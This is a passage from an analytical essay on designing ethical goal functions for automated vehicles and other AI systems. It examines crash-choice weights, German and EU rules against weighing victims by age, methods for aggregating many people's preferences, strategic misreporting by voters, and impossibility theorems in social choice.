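| Fair innings (victim's age) | 80 or over | 0 | −0.48 |
| | 50–70 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| | 20–49 | −1.77 | −0.63 |
| | Child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Legality of the manoeuvre | Fully legal | 0 | 0.02 |
| | Minor infraction | −1.71 | −0.58 |
| | Moderate infraction | −1.24 | −0.65 |
| | Severe violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | 0 | −0.34 |
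| | Low | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| | Moderate | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| | High | −0.60 | −1.00 |

### One decision worked through

Suppose a car can no longer avoid hitting somebody. If it stays in its lane (option A), it will severely injure a 35-year-old on a pedestrian crossing, who will suffer moderate distress. If it cuts briefly into a bus lane (option B), it will kill an 85-year-old who ran out without looking. Option B also causes severe trauma and involves a minor infraction. Neither option does much environmental harm.

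Both options are in the high-harm group, so the critical weights decide:

A: 0.45 − 0.99 − 1.89 − 1.77 = −4.20

B: −0.70 − 1.54 − 1.71 = −3.95

B scores higher by 0.25, so the car kills the 85-year-old. Physical harm (1.15), psychological harm (0.55) and legality (1.71) add up to 3.41 in favour of A, while responsibility (1.89) and age (1.77) add up to 3.66 in favour of B.

If B's score is 0.25 higher, about 56 per cent of people like the participants would be expected to choose B, since 1 / (1 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.56. But the car would choose B every time, because it takes the option with the higher score.

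The sums leave out two constants that the model adds according to where an option appears on the page, 2.44 for the first option and 2.15 for the second. The gap of 0.29 is not statistically significant, and the order of options on a page is irrelevant to a car's decision. But adding the constants would make A the winner.

The weights are also uncertain. The weight for a victim aged 20–49 has a standard error of 0.63, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3.0 to −0.5. An estimated 81 per cent of people would choose B at one end of that range, and 73 per cent would choose A at the other.

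### What a citizen or a court might say

Many citizens would object to the car killing one person to spare another an injury. Although all the participants said that a car should always take physical harm into account, some described making similar choices, such as letting a person over 80 die rather than leaving a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. Others doubted that being at fault makes it right for someone to suffer a worse injury.

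The dead person's family could also ask who set the weights. Four-fifths of the participants were between 18 and 24, and none was over 54. The heaviest age penalty in the critical model is for harming people between 20 and 49, and most participants were in that age group or soon would be.

A court would have firmer grounds for objecting. Germany's road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has included detailed rules for driverless cars since 2021. Under these rules, a car that cannot avoid harm must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If lives are at risk whichever way it goes, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes the same ban a condition for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the European Union, including the Netherlands.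 An amendment in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dealt mainly with automated parking and left the ban unchanged.

Choosing B conflicts with the priority for human life, because it sacrifices a life to prevent an injury. It may also break the ban on weighing personal characteristics, but this is less clear. If A threatened nothing worse than an injury, only one life was at stake. But no car can predict with certainty that a crash will disable a pedestrian without killing them. In practice, both people's lives would be at risk, and the car could not lawfully take their ages into account.

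The German rules grew out of *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of the government Ethics Commission mentioned earlier. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics who sat on the commission, told Just Auto that nobody may program a car along the lines of "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". The critical weights come close to doing that, though they let other factors outweigh age. Gros and colleagues point out that age influenced participants' choices even though participants often called age-based priority ethically problematic and German law is said to forbid it.

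A regulator could set all the age weights to zero. In the worked example, A would then score 1.52 higher than B, and a predicted 82 per cent of people would favour it. The function would still not be lawful. If staying in the lane were the minor infraction and cutting across were legal, B would score 1.90 higher than A even without the age weights, and the car would again kill one person to spare another an injury. To comply with the German act, the designers would also need a rule that puts avoiding deaths above everything else.

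Responsibility is harder to judge. The Ethics Commission's examples of forbidden personal features are age, gender and physical or mental constitution, whereas running into the road is something a person does. The Commission also held that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which gives some support for considering who caused the danger. But a car would have to judge fault in a fraction of a second, and an 85-year-old who runs into traffic may be confused rather than careless.

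The Commission had a more basic objection to programming such choices. It argued that a real dilemma between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so no rule set in advance can be beyond ethical question. It wanted engineers to concentrate on preventing dilemmas, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide what the car should do in the remaining cases, because a car with no rule for them will still hit one person or the other.

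### How well the function predicts choices

To test their models, Gros and colleagues divided the choices into five parts and predicted each part using models fitted to the other four. With the "no action" answers left out, the models predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly on average, ranging from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent across the five parts. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

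No function that gives everyone the same answer could have scored close to 100 per cent, because the participants disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.29, which means two participants who saw the same scenario made the same choice a little over 60 per cent of the time.

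This also gives a rough upper limit on accuracy. If A and B are equally popular overall, alpha is approximately the average of (2m − 1)² over the scenarios, where m is the share of people who chose the more popular option. The average of m can then be no higher than (1 + √0.29)/2, or about 77 per cent. The models' accuracy was therefore about halfway between guessing and the best that any single function could achieve.

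By the usual standards, 0.29 is poor. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reply that people hold legitimately different moral values, so low agreement need not mean bad data, and that they know of no similar study that reports the figure at all. This is a fair answer, because researchers usually apply the benchmark to people who are classifying the same material and are supposed to reach the same result. (How to combine people who disagree is a separate problem.)

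But some of the disagreement may be noise, and several participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. The questionnaire repeated at least one scenario to check this, but the published results don't include how often people gave the same answer twice. Instead, Gros and colleagues cite how often participants switched between options from one task to the next, which was 55.8 per cent of the time. That rules out people always clicking the same button, but not random clicking, which would give a rate of about 50 per cent.

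The accuracy test was also easy. Each of the five parts contained 417 or 418 choices, which suggests that the researchers divided up individual answers rather than whole scenarios. If so, the models were fitted to dozens of other people's answers to every scenario they had to predict. A list of the most popular answer to each of the 30 scenarios might do just as well, but it would be useless to a car in a new scenario. Testing the models on scenarios left out of the fitting would show whether the weights carry over to new situations.

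The other measure of quality, McFadden's rho-squared, looks better than it should for a different reason. It compares the model's fit with that of a baseline. Gros and colleagues report 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one, but their baseline treats all three options as equally likely, although people almost never chose "no action". If the baseline instead uses the actual share of "no action" answers and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the combined figure falls from 0.45 to about 0.26.

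Only 19 per cent of participants said that the list of attributes completely defined how an automated car should decide, while 48 per cent answered "maybe" and 33 per cent "no". Many of the additions they suggested were attributes that Gros and colleagues had dropped to keep the questionnaire simple, such as damage to the car. Other participants wanted to know about the weather or how certain the outcomes were. The researchers answer that a car would already have allowed for these when it estimated each manoeuvre's consequences.

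Some participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them if the victim was a child. A plain sum can't represent this, however many factors it includes, because it gives responsibility the same weight at every age. Gros and colleagues suggest adding interactions between factors in future work.

### What the individual weights mean

Only the differences between levels of the same attribute are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every level would raise the utility of both options equally. The weight of 0.45 for a severe injury therefore shows that people considered death worse by 1.15, not that they liked injuries. For the same reason, testing whether a single weight differs from zero is pointless. The non-critical weight for minimal environmental harm, −0.34, differs significantly from zero even though it belongs to the mildest level.

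In the critical model, several differences have the wrong sign. The penalty for harming an adult under 50 is 0.47 larger than for harming a child, although the attribute is supposed to measure how much of life a person has already had. The penalty for a minor infraction is also 0.47 larger than for a moderate one, so a car following these weights would speed through a residential area rather than cross briefly into a bus lane, other things being equal. Low environmental damage scores better than minimal damage. The non-critical weights are in the expected order, apart from the two oldest age groups and a trivial difference between the two lowest levels of environmental harm.

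The small number of scenarios may be the reason. For each pair of actions, the choices between A and B give one piece of information, namely how strongly people leaned towards one of them. The critical scenarios supplied 12 such pieces, but the critical model had 15 unknowns: 14 differences between levels and the effect of being listed first. The choices between A and B cannot settle all 15, however many people take part, so the rest of the information has to come from the few people who chose "no action". The non-critical model had 18 scenarios for 17 unknowns, which is barely enough.

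Writing more scenarios would fix this, but recruiting more students would not. Designers could also require the levels to stay in order, so that a worse violation never improves a score.

When the data cannot separate two weights, their estimates become strongly correlated, because raising one has almost the same effect on the predictions as changing the other. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs with a correlation stronger than 0.8 in the critical model and 30 in the non-critical one. They first interpret some of these correlations as moral connections in participants' minds, such as one between severe trauma and a victim's responsibility. Later they treat the correlations as a statistical problem, which is correct, because a correlation between two estimates reflects how well the experiment could separate their effects and is not evidence of how people think.

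They dealt with the problem by dropping or merging levels until each model had about 14 parameters, and they report that the remaining parameters all had the expected signs. These smaller models achieved the 63.8 per cent accuracy. The published weights, including those in the worked example, come from the larger models, so the accuracy figure doesn't directly apply to them.

The two columns of weights are also hard to compare because the models have different units. Gros and colleagues note that harming someone with no responsibility lowers utility by 1.90 in critical scenarios and 0.72 in non-critical ones, and conclude that blame matters more when lives are at stake. But if people answered more consistently in critical scenarios, all the critical weights would be larger even if nobody's values had changed.

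Dividing one difference by another from the same model cancels the unit, so the next table expresses each difference as a multiple of the penalty for a severe violation relative to a fully legal manoeuvre.

| Change | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Victim fully responsible → not responsible (on a crossing) | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Victim aged 80 or over → child | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Moderate distress → severe trauma | 0.29 | 1.45 |
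| Minimal → high environmental harm | 0.32 | 0.65 |

Measured this way, responsibility and age do count about twice as much in critical scenarios as in the others, while trauma and environmental damage count for less. Unlike the researchers' earlier relevance ratings, these choices provide some evidence that weights change with the level of danger, but the evidence is weak because the experiment estimates the weights for critical scenarios poorly.

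A mixed logit, the model used in the dental study, could help with the disagreement between people, but it would not make up for having too few scenarios. It lets each weight vary from person to person instead of estimating one value for everybody. Gros and colleagues considered this model but judged that they had too little data for it, and they recommend it for larger studies.

### Putting severe harm first

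The rule applied before the two logits has less evidence than any of the weights. None of the 2,088 choices tested it, because no scenario set a low-harm option against a high-harm one. Gros and colleagues based the rule on the pilot study, in which physical harm consistently dominated people's decisions. They say the results validate their two-part structure and that the models' quick convergence supports it. The results give some support for separate weights, but none for the rule. Quick convergence isn't evidence either way, because a standard logit has a single best fit that software normally finds easily.

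The rule may still describe what most people would do when outcomes are certain. Few would let a car disable one pedestrian to save another from a small fracture. But the rule is absolute, and some people might hesitate to follow it if preventing a severe injury meant accepting a small fracture together with lasting psychological trauma, a red-light violation and large-scale destruction of the surroundings.

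It also draws the line in a strange place, between minor and severe injury. Nothing can outweigh the step across that line, but the step from a severe injury to death is open to trade-offs, which is why the 85-year-old in the worked example was killed. The German act gives the highest priority to life, so a legislator would be more likely to draw the line between injury and death.

Risk causes the biggest difficulty. A car chooses between manoeuvres that could each end in several ways, not between a certain fracture and a certain disability. If any chance of a severe injury puts a manoeuvre in the high-harm group, nearly every manoeuvre belongs there and the rule almost never applies. A rule that counted only the most likely result would not account for a 40 per cent chance of disabling someone.

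Gros and colleagues suggest thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, with fast vehicles, vulnerable road users and imminent collisions as signs of a critical situation. They add that braking may make a critical situation non-critical while it is still unfolding. They acknowledge that thresholds create grey zones, where misclassifying a situation could lead to inconsistent decisions. For example, a car with a 5 per cent threshold would treat a risk of 4.9 per cent quite differently from one of 5.1 per cent.

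Calculating expected utility would avoid the thresholds, but the two logits make this impossible. A swerve might have a 20 per cent chance of causing a severe injury and an 80 per cent chance of harming nobody. The car would have to average a critical utility with a non-critical one, but the two are in different units.

Even with a common unit, the function would need a number for how much worse the high-harm group is. Suppose that every low-harm outcome gets a bonus, K. When outcomes are certain, any K big enough to outweigh the other attributes together gives the same decisions as the rule. With risky outcomes, the size of K matters. In an invented case, braking leads for certain to a low-harm outcome worth K − 5, because it causes distress and breaks a traffic rule. Swerving leads to a harmless outcome worth K, except that with probability q it causes a severe injury worth 0. Swerving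 has the higher expected utility if

(1 − q)K > K − 5, or q < 5/K

The car should swerve as long as the risk of a severe injury is below 50 per cent if K is 10, or below 0.5 per cent if K is 1,000. An absolute rule amounts to an infinite K, so the car should never risk a severe injury to avoid a lesser harm. Such a rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so no ordinary utility function can represent it.

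Researchers could measure K by asking people about risks directly. In one experiment in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants programmed a car that could drive either towards pedestrians or into a wall, which would endanger its driver. For five levels of risk to the driver, from 10 to 90 per cent, they used a slider to set how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car would drive into the wall. They could also program it always to drive into the wall or always towards the pedestrians. A similar question about minor and severe injuries would give a value for K and identify the people who reject any such trade-off.

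## Combining many people's functions into one

Gros and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to everyone's answers, although their participants agreed only weakly (an alpha of 0.29). Fitting one model to many people combines their views but leaves the rule for combining them implicit. Aliman and Kester propose making the rule explicit by giving each member of society a personal function and adding the functions up.

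### A formula for a whole society

Aliman and Kester describe four steps:

1. People agree on how to test the finished function, for example by how satisfied society is with the AI system over time.
2. They agree on a list of measurable parameters that matter to society as a whole.
3. Each person writes a personal function, using whichever parameters on the list they consider relevant.
4. Somebody adds the personal functions together.

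The result is

U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

- n stands for a person, and the first sum runs over all N people who take part.
- Cᵢ is a cluster of parameters that tend to vary together, such as a car's speed and the injuries it would cause. A parameter that varies independently forms its own cluster.
- fᵢⁿ is person n's preference function for that cluster, which turns the measurements into a score. It can be a straight line, or it can bend so that each further improvement adds less than the last, or more.
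- wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n puts on the cluster. Each person's weights add up to 1, like a single vote that they can divide as they wish.

None of these steps requires people to agree on the weights. Someone who thinks a car must never consider a victim's age can give age a weight of zero, but age will still count in the total if other people give it weight. To exclude it altogether, the objector has to persuade others to leave age off the list or get a legal ban added as a constraint.

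### Three citizens and a missing scale

Suppose a society of three people must choose between two driving styles, P and Q. P is cautious and scores 0.9 on safety but 0.2 on journey time. Q is faster and scores 0.6 on safety and 0.8 on journey time.

| | Weights (safety / time) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Second citizen | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Third citizen | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
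| Total | | 1.86 | 2.04 |

Q wins, although two of the three citizens prefer P. The third favours Q by 0.51, while the other two together favour P by only 0.33. Supporters of adding would say it is meant to work this way, since a majority vote ignores how strongly people feel.

But the total makes sense only if a point on the third citizen's scale is worth the same as a point on the others'. If we halve all of the third citizen's scores, P wins by 1.725 to 1.65. A utility scale has no natural unit, so halving the scores doesn't change what the third citizen wants. P wins whenever the third citizen's points are worth less than about 65 per cent of the others'.

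The formula doesn't fix that scale. The weights must add up to 1, but Aliman and Kester don't say how high or low the preference functions can go, so the halving could happen in those functions. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

Designers could require every preference function to run from 0 to 1, in which case Q wins. Everyone's scale would then have the same length, but that length may not represent the same strength of concern for each person. The third citizen might be a courier whose job depends on arriving on time, or a commuter who likes to be early, and the rule treats both alike.

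People compare strangers' interests all the time. They can see without a theory that a broken leg matters more to one person than a five-minute delay does to another. Such comparisons are rough, but they may be good enough, because designers can work out how much the scales would have to differ to change the decision. In this case, they would have to ask whether the third citizen's concern deserves less than 65 per cent of the weight of the others'.

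Another argument for scales of equal length is political. Aliman and Kester add up judgements about what is ethical, so the scores are closer to votes than to measurements of how well people fare. In an election, citizens with strong feelings get no extra vote. The argument is weaker when the decision affects some people much more than others, as when only the pedestrians bear the risk.

### What Arrow ruled out

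The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. He therefore asked what a society could do with rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents his answer as a conflict between five conditions:

- The procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking for society, possibly with ties.
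- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- How society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five.

Combining preferences by majority vote can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose a car could brake, mount the kerb or cross into the oncoming lane. The first of three citizens ranks these in that order. The second prefers the kerb, then crossing, then braking, and the third prefers crossing, then braking, then the kerb. Two of the three prefer braking to the kerb, two prefer the kerb to crossing, and two prefer crossing to braking, so a majority would prefer a different action whatever the car does.

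Adding utilities avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses information that Arrow excluded. Options can always be ranked by their totals, an option that everyone prefers gets a higher total, and a third option can't affect the comparison between two others. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call using such richer information the most promising way around Arrow's result.

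The utilities must be comparable between people as well as cardinal. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility returns if society's ranking must stay the same when anyone's scale is stretched. The example of the three citizens illustrates why, since stretching one person's scale changed the winner.

One way to address this is to give each person's best available option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. With only P and Q available, this amounts to a majority vote, which P wins by 2 to 1. The result changes if a third driving style, R, is added that scores 0 on safety and 0.2 on journey time. All three citizens rank R last, so it becomes the 0 on everyone's scale. This changes the gaps between P and Q, and Q wins by 2.57 to 2.15. Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the winner, which breaks Arrow's last condition. Designers can prevent this by fixing the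 ends of the scale in advance, for example at the worst and best levels of every parameter, but they then have to justify that choice.

### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three assumptions behind his Aggregation Theorem, which applies to a fixed group of people choosing between lotteries:

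- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking by how good they are overall obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall utility of an outcome is the sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, if their scales are suitably chosen.

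A coin toss shows where the adding comes from. Suppose Ann and Ben could each end up safe or hurt. In the first gamble, heads means that both are safe and tails that both are hurt. In the second, heads means that only Ann is safe and tails that only Ben is. Each of them has an even chance of safety in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben. By the third assumption, they are equally good overall. If W is the overall utility, then

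½W(both safe) + ½W(neither safe) = ½W(only Ann safe) + ½W(only Ben safe)

If we set W(neither safe) to 0, the value of both being safe must equal the value of Ann's safety plus the value of Ben's.

Someone who cares about equality may reject the third assumption in this case, because the first gamble always gives Ann and Ben the same outcome, while the second always leaves one hurt and the other safe. The second assumption also has critics, including the economist Peter Diamond. If saving Ann is as good as saving Ben, expected utility implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing Ann, but many people would find the coin toss fairer. A function of transitions can partly accommodate this view by scoring the coin toss as a feature of the action.

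Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't settle the choice between P and Q, because the third citizen's original scale and the halved one both give a sum of the required form. Harsanyi's argument supports adding utilities but doesn't determine how much each person's utility should count.

Economists and philosophers have mostly argued about whether Harsanyi's sum amounts to utilitarianism. Someone who dislikes gambling might have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of 0.7 when their well-being is only midway between its worst and best levels. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would count 0.5, while Harsanyi would count 0.7. Sen and John Weymark concluded that Harsanyi hadn't defended utilitarianism. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark writes that the objection rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while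 a utilitarian conclusion needs cardinal utility.

Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no meaning precise enough to make 0.5 the correct figure. Harsanyi's method was one way to give it such a meaning, so she considers the disagreement a matter of words. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead try to answer Sen formally, by adding assumptions to the theorem.

Greaves makes a good case about the word, but the difference between the two numbers still matters to an engineer. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities derived from preferences between gambles, so it doesn't support weights inferred from choices without probabilities, like those in the driving study. The theorem also adds up what is good for each person, whereas Aliman and Kester add up each person's opinion about what is right.

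### Alternatives to adding

Societies can combine the same scores in other ways. The table applies five rules to the three citizens.

| Rule | P | Q | Winner | Winner if the third citizen's scores are halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.86 | 2.04 | Q | P |
| Lowest score (maximin) | 0.27 | 0.62 | Q | Q |
| Product | 0.17 | 0.31 | Q | Q |
| Middle score (median) | 0.76 | 0.64 | P | P |
| Majority vote | 2 | 1 | P | P |

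Maximin and the product depend on the zero point, though they seem to avoid the problem of scale. Adding 1 to both of the third citizen's scores doesn't change the gap between the sums, but it makes P win under both maximin and the product. Only the majority vote needs no comparison between people, and it ignores how strongly they feel.

Maximin comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing which member they would be. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but assumed that the chooser had an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility, which means choosing the rules with the highest sum of utilities.

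Rawls's maximin rule is much less attractive for combining moral opinions than for judging how people fare. In a country of millions, the lowest score for any policy will often come from somebody with extreme views, and maximin would let that person decide. To account for how people fare, a society could include the risk to the most endangered road user as a parameter, and citizens could give it as much weight as they liked.

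### Averaging 1.3 million voters

The largest attempt to combine individual functions is *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players to estimate the weight each player gave to 23 features. These included whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many there were of each of 20 types, such as female doctors and dogs. The researchers then averaged the weights across all players. In a dilemma, a self-driving car would choose the option that scores highest with the average weights.

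They also proved that many common voting rules would accept this option as a winner. The proof applies to voters generated by the averaged model, in which everyone's preferences vary randomly around the same weights, so it doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant for the real players. If a fifth of them held opposite values, averaging would have merged those values with everyone else's before any voting rule was applied.

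The researchers compared the averaged model with a slower method on 3,000 test dilemmas. The slower method drew players at random, used their individual models to rank the options and gave each option points for its position. The two methods chose the same option 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. These figures measure how closely the averaged model matches the slower method. They don't measure whether the choices are right or whether the individual models describe the players accurately.

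The individual models may be unreliable because the average player made only about 14 choices, fewer than the number of features. In a simulation with ten features, the predicted winner was correct 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of choices and point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that all the players' weights come from a common distribution. Everyone's answers then help to estimate each player's weights, which made the predictions more accurate.

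Their method also settles the problem of scale by default. It assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so players who answer more consistently get larger weights and have more influence on the average.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the experiment's purpose changed. It reports that Edmond Awad described the original experiment as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his co-authors also helped write the proposal for automating decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases that technical and legal rules had failed to resolve. They were also working on a more promising application with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters there were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who knew the work. Many of them compared up to 100 pairs, and the resulting models predicted their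 choices about 90 per cent of the time.

### When it pays to exaggerate

So far, everyone has reported their weights honestly. If the first two citizens realise that Q is about to win, they can claim to care only about safety. P then wins by 2.07 to 1.98. The third citizen can respond by claiming to care only about journey time, which produces a tie at 2.0. The total no longer contains any information about how strongly each citizen really feels.

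Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this problem for the kind of averaging Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. They imagined a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group. Each group reports its weights as an arrow of fixed length, so it can change the arrow's direction but can't gain influence by making it longer. The car follows the direction of the average.

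The minority does badly even when everyone is honest. Suppose it makes up 30 per cent of the population and cares only about journey time, while the majority cares only about safety. The arrows representing their values are then at right angles and, under the paper's geometry, the minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes between the two groups. If the groups' values are more opposed, with the arrows 150 degrees apart, the minority wins only about 13 per cent.

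When the groups report strategically, the majority can always choose a report that makes the average line up exactly with its true preferences. In the right-angle case, it would pretend to prefer longer journeys, turning its arrow about 25 degrees away from the minority's. This cancels the minority's influence, so the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues show that the same happens whenever the game has a stable outcome, where each group makes one definite report and neither can gain by changing it. No such outcome exists when the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed.

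Real groups are less uniform. A rule against negative weights would also prevent this lie, but not the three citizens' exaggerations. Students paid 10 euros to fill in a questionnaire have little reason to lie, but an official survey setting the rules for every car in the country would give taxi firms and cycling clubs a reason to coach their members.

Taking the median of each weight would make individual exaggeration pointless. The three citizens' median weight on safety is 0.8, and it stays there if the first citizen claims 1.0 instead of 0.9. But with two uniform groups, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every disagreement even when everyone is honest.

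Picking one citizen at random and using that person's weights would remove the incentive to lie and give each group a chance of winning proportional to its size. Economists have long found this method unattractive because it leaves too much to luck. If every car drew its own citizen, two cars might also behave differently in the same emergency, which a public goal function is supposed to help prevent.

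Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that strategic voting is beneficial when outcomes are judged by voters' total utility. That may hold for some voting rules, but a higher total does little to help a minority that loses every dispute.

### Grave harms and shared agreement

Even when people report their preferences honestly, adding them up can let many small gains outweigh a serious loss to a few people. Suppose a city considers letting automated cars wait on the dropped kerbs that wheelchair users need to cross the road. If 10,000 passengers each gain 0.01 units of utility and 50 wheelchair users each lose 1, the total rises by 50. An AI that maximises the total would let the cars wait there, even though they would stop wheelchair users from crossing.

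One remedy is to give them a right of access that the total cannot override. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes rights as a common way for societies to protect what they agree on while leaving room for disagreement elsewhere. Rights can't replace the whole function. Any moving car puts somebody at some risk, so an absolute right against risk would stop all traffic. Rights work best for specific protections, such as access to a crossing.

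Korinek and Balwit focus on the difference between direct alignment, in which an AI system serves its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it serves the goals of society, including everyone it affects. A self-driving car that rushes its passenger to work by frightening pedestrians may be directly aligned but not socially aligned. They argue that a complete social ranking is generally unattainable, so AI systems should follow the partial ranking that people agree on.

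For the three citizens, this rules out R, which everyone ranks last, but leaves P and Q unranked. The car still has to drive in one of those two styles. Korinek and Balwit would leave some of these choices to the operator, as markets do with product design, and have political institutions resolve the rest.

They also suggest extending the partial ranking by adding preferences that nearly everyone shares. The threshold has to be high. If two thirds were enough, the three citizens who disagreed about braking, the kerb and the oncoming lane would bring back the cycle, because each preference in it has exactly two-thirds support.

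For a fixed group of people, a plain sum cannot select an option that everyone likes less than some alternative, although Korinek and Balwit warn that plain sums can do this. If everybody gives Q a higher score than P, Q must have the higher total.

### Can unanimous judges be wrong?

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that an AI system should sometimes go against a unanimous preference. They combine moral theories instead of individual people's functions, weighting each theory by the share of people who support it. They then adjust the weights to the situation, because some theories depend on predictions that a machine may not be able to make reliably.

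In their example, a small firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room holds scarce insulin that may save many lives if the blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under one theory, which has 60 per cent support, actions are judged by their consequences. Saving the left room scores 1 and saving the right room scores 0. Under the other, which has 40 per cent support, actions are judged by rules where the theory has them and by consequences otherwise. Saving the left room then scores 4 and saving the right room scores 3.

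The left room ranks higher under both theories, and with the original weights it scores 2.2 against the right room's 1.2. But the robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of every judgement that relies on prediction to a tenth, then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1. Both judgements about the left room rely on prediction, so rescaling returns their weights to 60 and 40 per cent. For the right room, the second theory's judgement relies on a rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to about 87 per cent. The right room's score becomes 2.61, which is higher than the left room's 2.2, so the robot saves the patient.

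Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined figures. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains how the reversal happens but doesn't show that the robot is right to follow it, because at Berkeley the departmental figures gave the better picture of how the university treated women.

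The reversal also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, it still ranks the left room higher by the same margin, but the left room now wins 1 to 0. Such a shift can't change the winner in an ordinary weighted sum, which uses the same weights for every option. If the robot's prediction about the blockade is unreliable, a more direct remedy is to lower the estimated probability that the insulin will be needed. Both theories' scores could then change, and the left room might no longer rank higher under both.

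### Who counts as a member

For all these methods, someone has to decide whose functions to include. In Aliman and Kester's formula, that decision sets the number N and which people it counts. If someone is left out, their protection depends on whether other people care what happens to them.

Children can't be expected to fill in a questionnaire about car accidents, even though they can be victims of them. Their interests may be protected anyway, since Moral Machine players strongly favoured sparing the young. A society that wanted to protect them further could give parents an extra vote or appoint a guardian to write a function on their behalf. Both arrangements assume that the adult knows what the child needs. That assumption is fairly safe when the question is avoiding broken bones, but less safe when it is how much the freedom to play in the street is worth.

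Animals depend even more on people's goodwill. The same players strongly preferred humans to animals, and Gros and colleagues grouped animals with property under environmental harm. A guardian could represent animals too, but the problem of scale would be far worse, because nobody knows how to compare a dog's pain with a person's delay.

Whether a society's function should include foreigners' values depends on what the system does. A Dutch car that crosses into Germany can switch to the German function, just as a driver has to follow German traffic law. Switching doesn't work for a system that plans trade or energy policy, because it affects people who never come near the border. Korinek and Balwit distinguish between alignment with a group, a country and the whole world, and expect larger groups to agree on less. Worldwide, they find near-universal agreement on a few matters, such as avoiding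 human extinction.

Future people can't take part, and today's decisions affect how many of them there will be. If the formula included them, N would depend on the action, and a policy could raise the total by creating more people with positive scores. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed population, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations of different sizes can satisfy several plausible conditions at once. Aliman and Kester add up only the judgements of people who take part now. This keeps N fixed, but future people, who will live longest with the results, count only as much as present participants choose to weigh their interests.

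## Impossibility theorems, incomparable values and moral uncertainty

Arrhenius's proof about populations of different sizes is the starting point for the most serious theoretical objection to ethical goal functions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, used it to argue that any function that ranks every outcome must sometimes violate a principle that most people hold. The paper's subtitle is "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.)

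### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose a function adds up everyone's well-being on a scale where any score above 0 means a life worth living. A population of 10 billion people who each score 100 has a total of 1 trillion. A population of 10 trillion people who each score 1, so that the good in their lives barely outweighs the bad, has a total of 10 trillion. The function therefore ranks the second population above the first.

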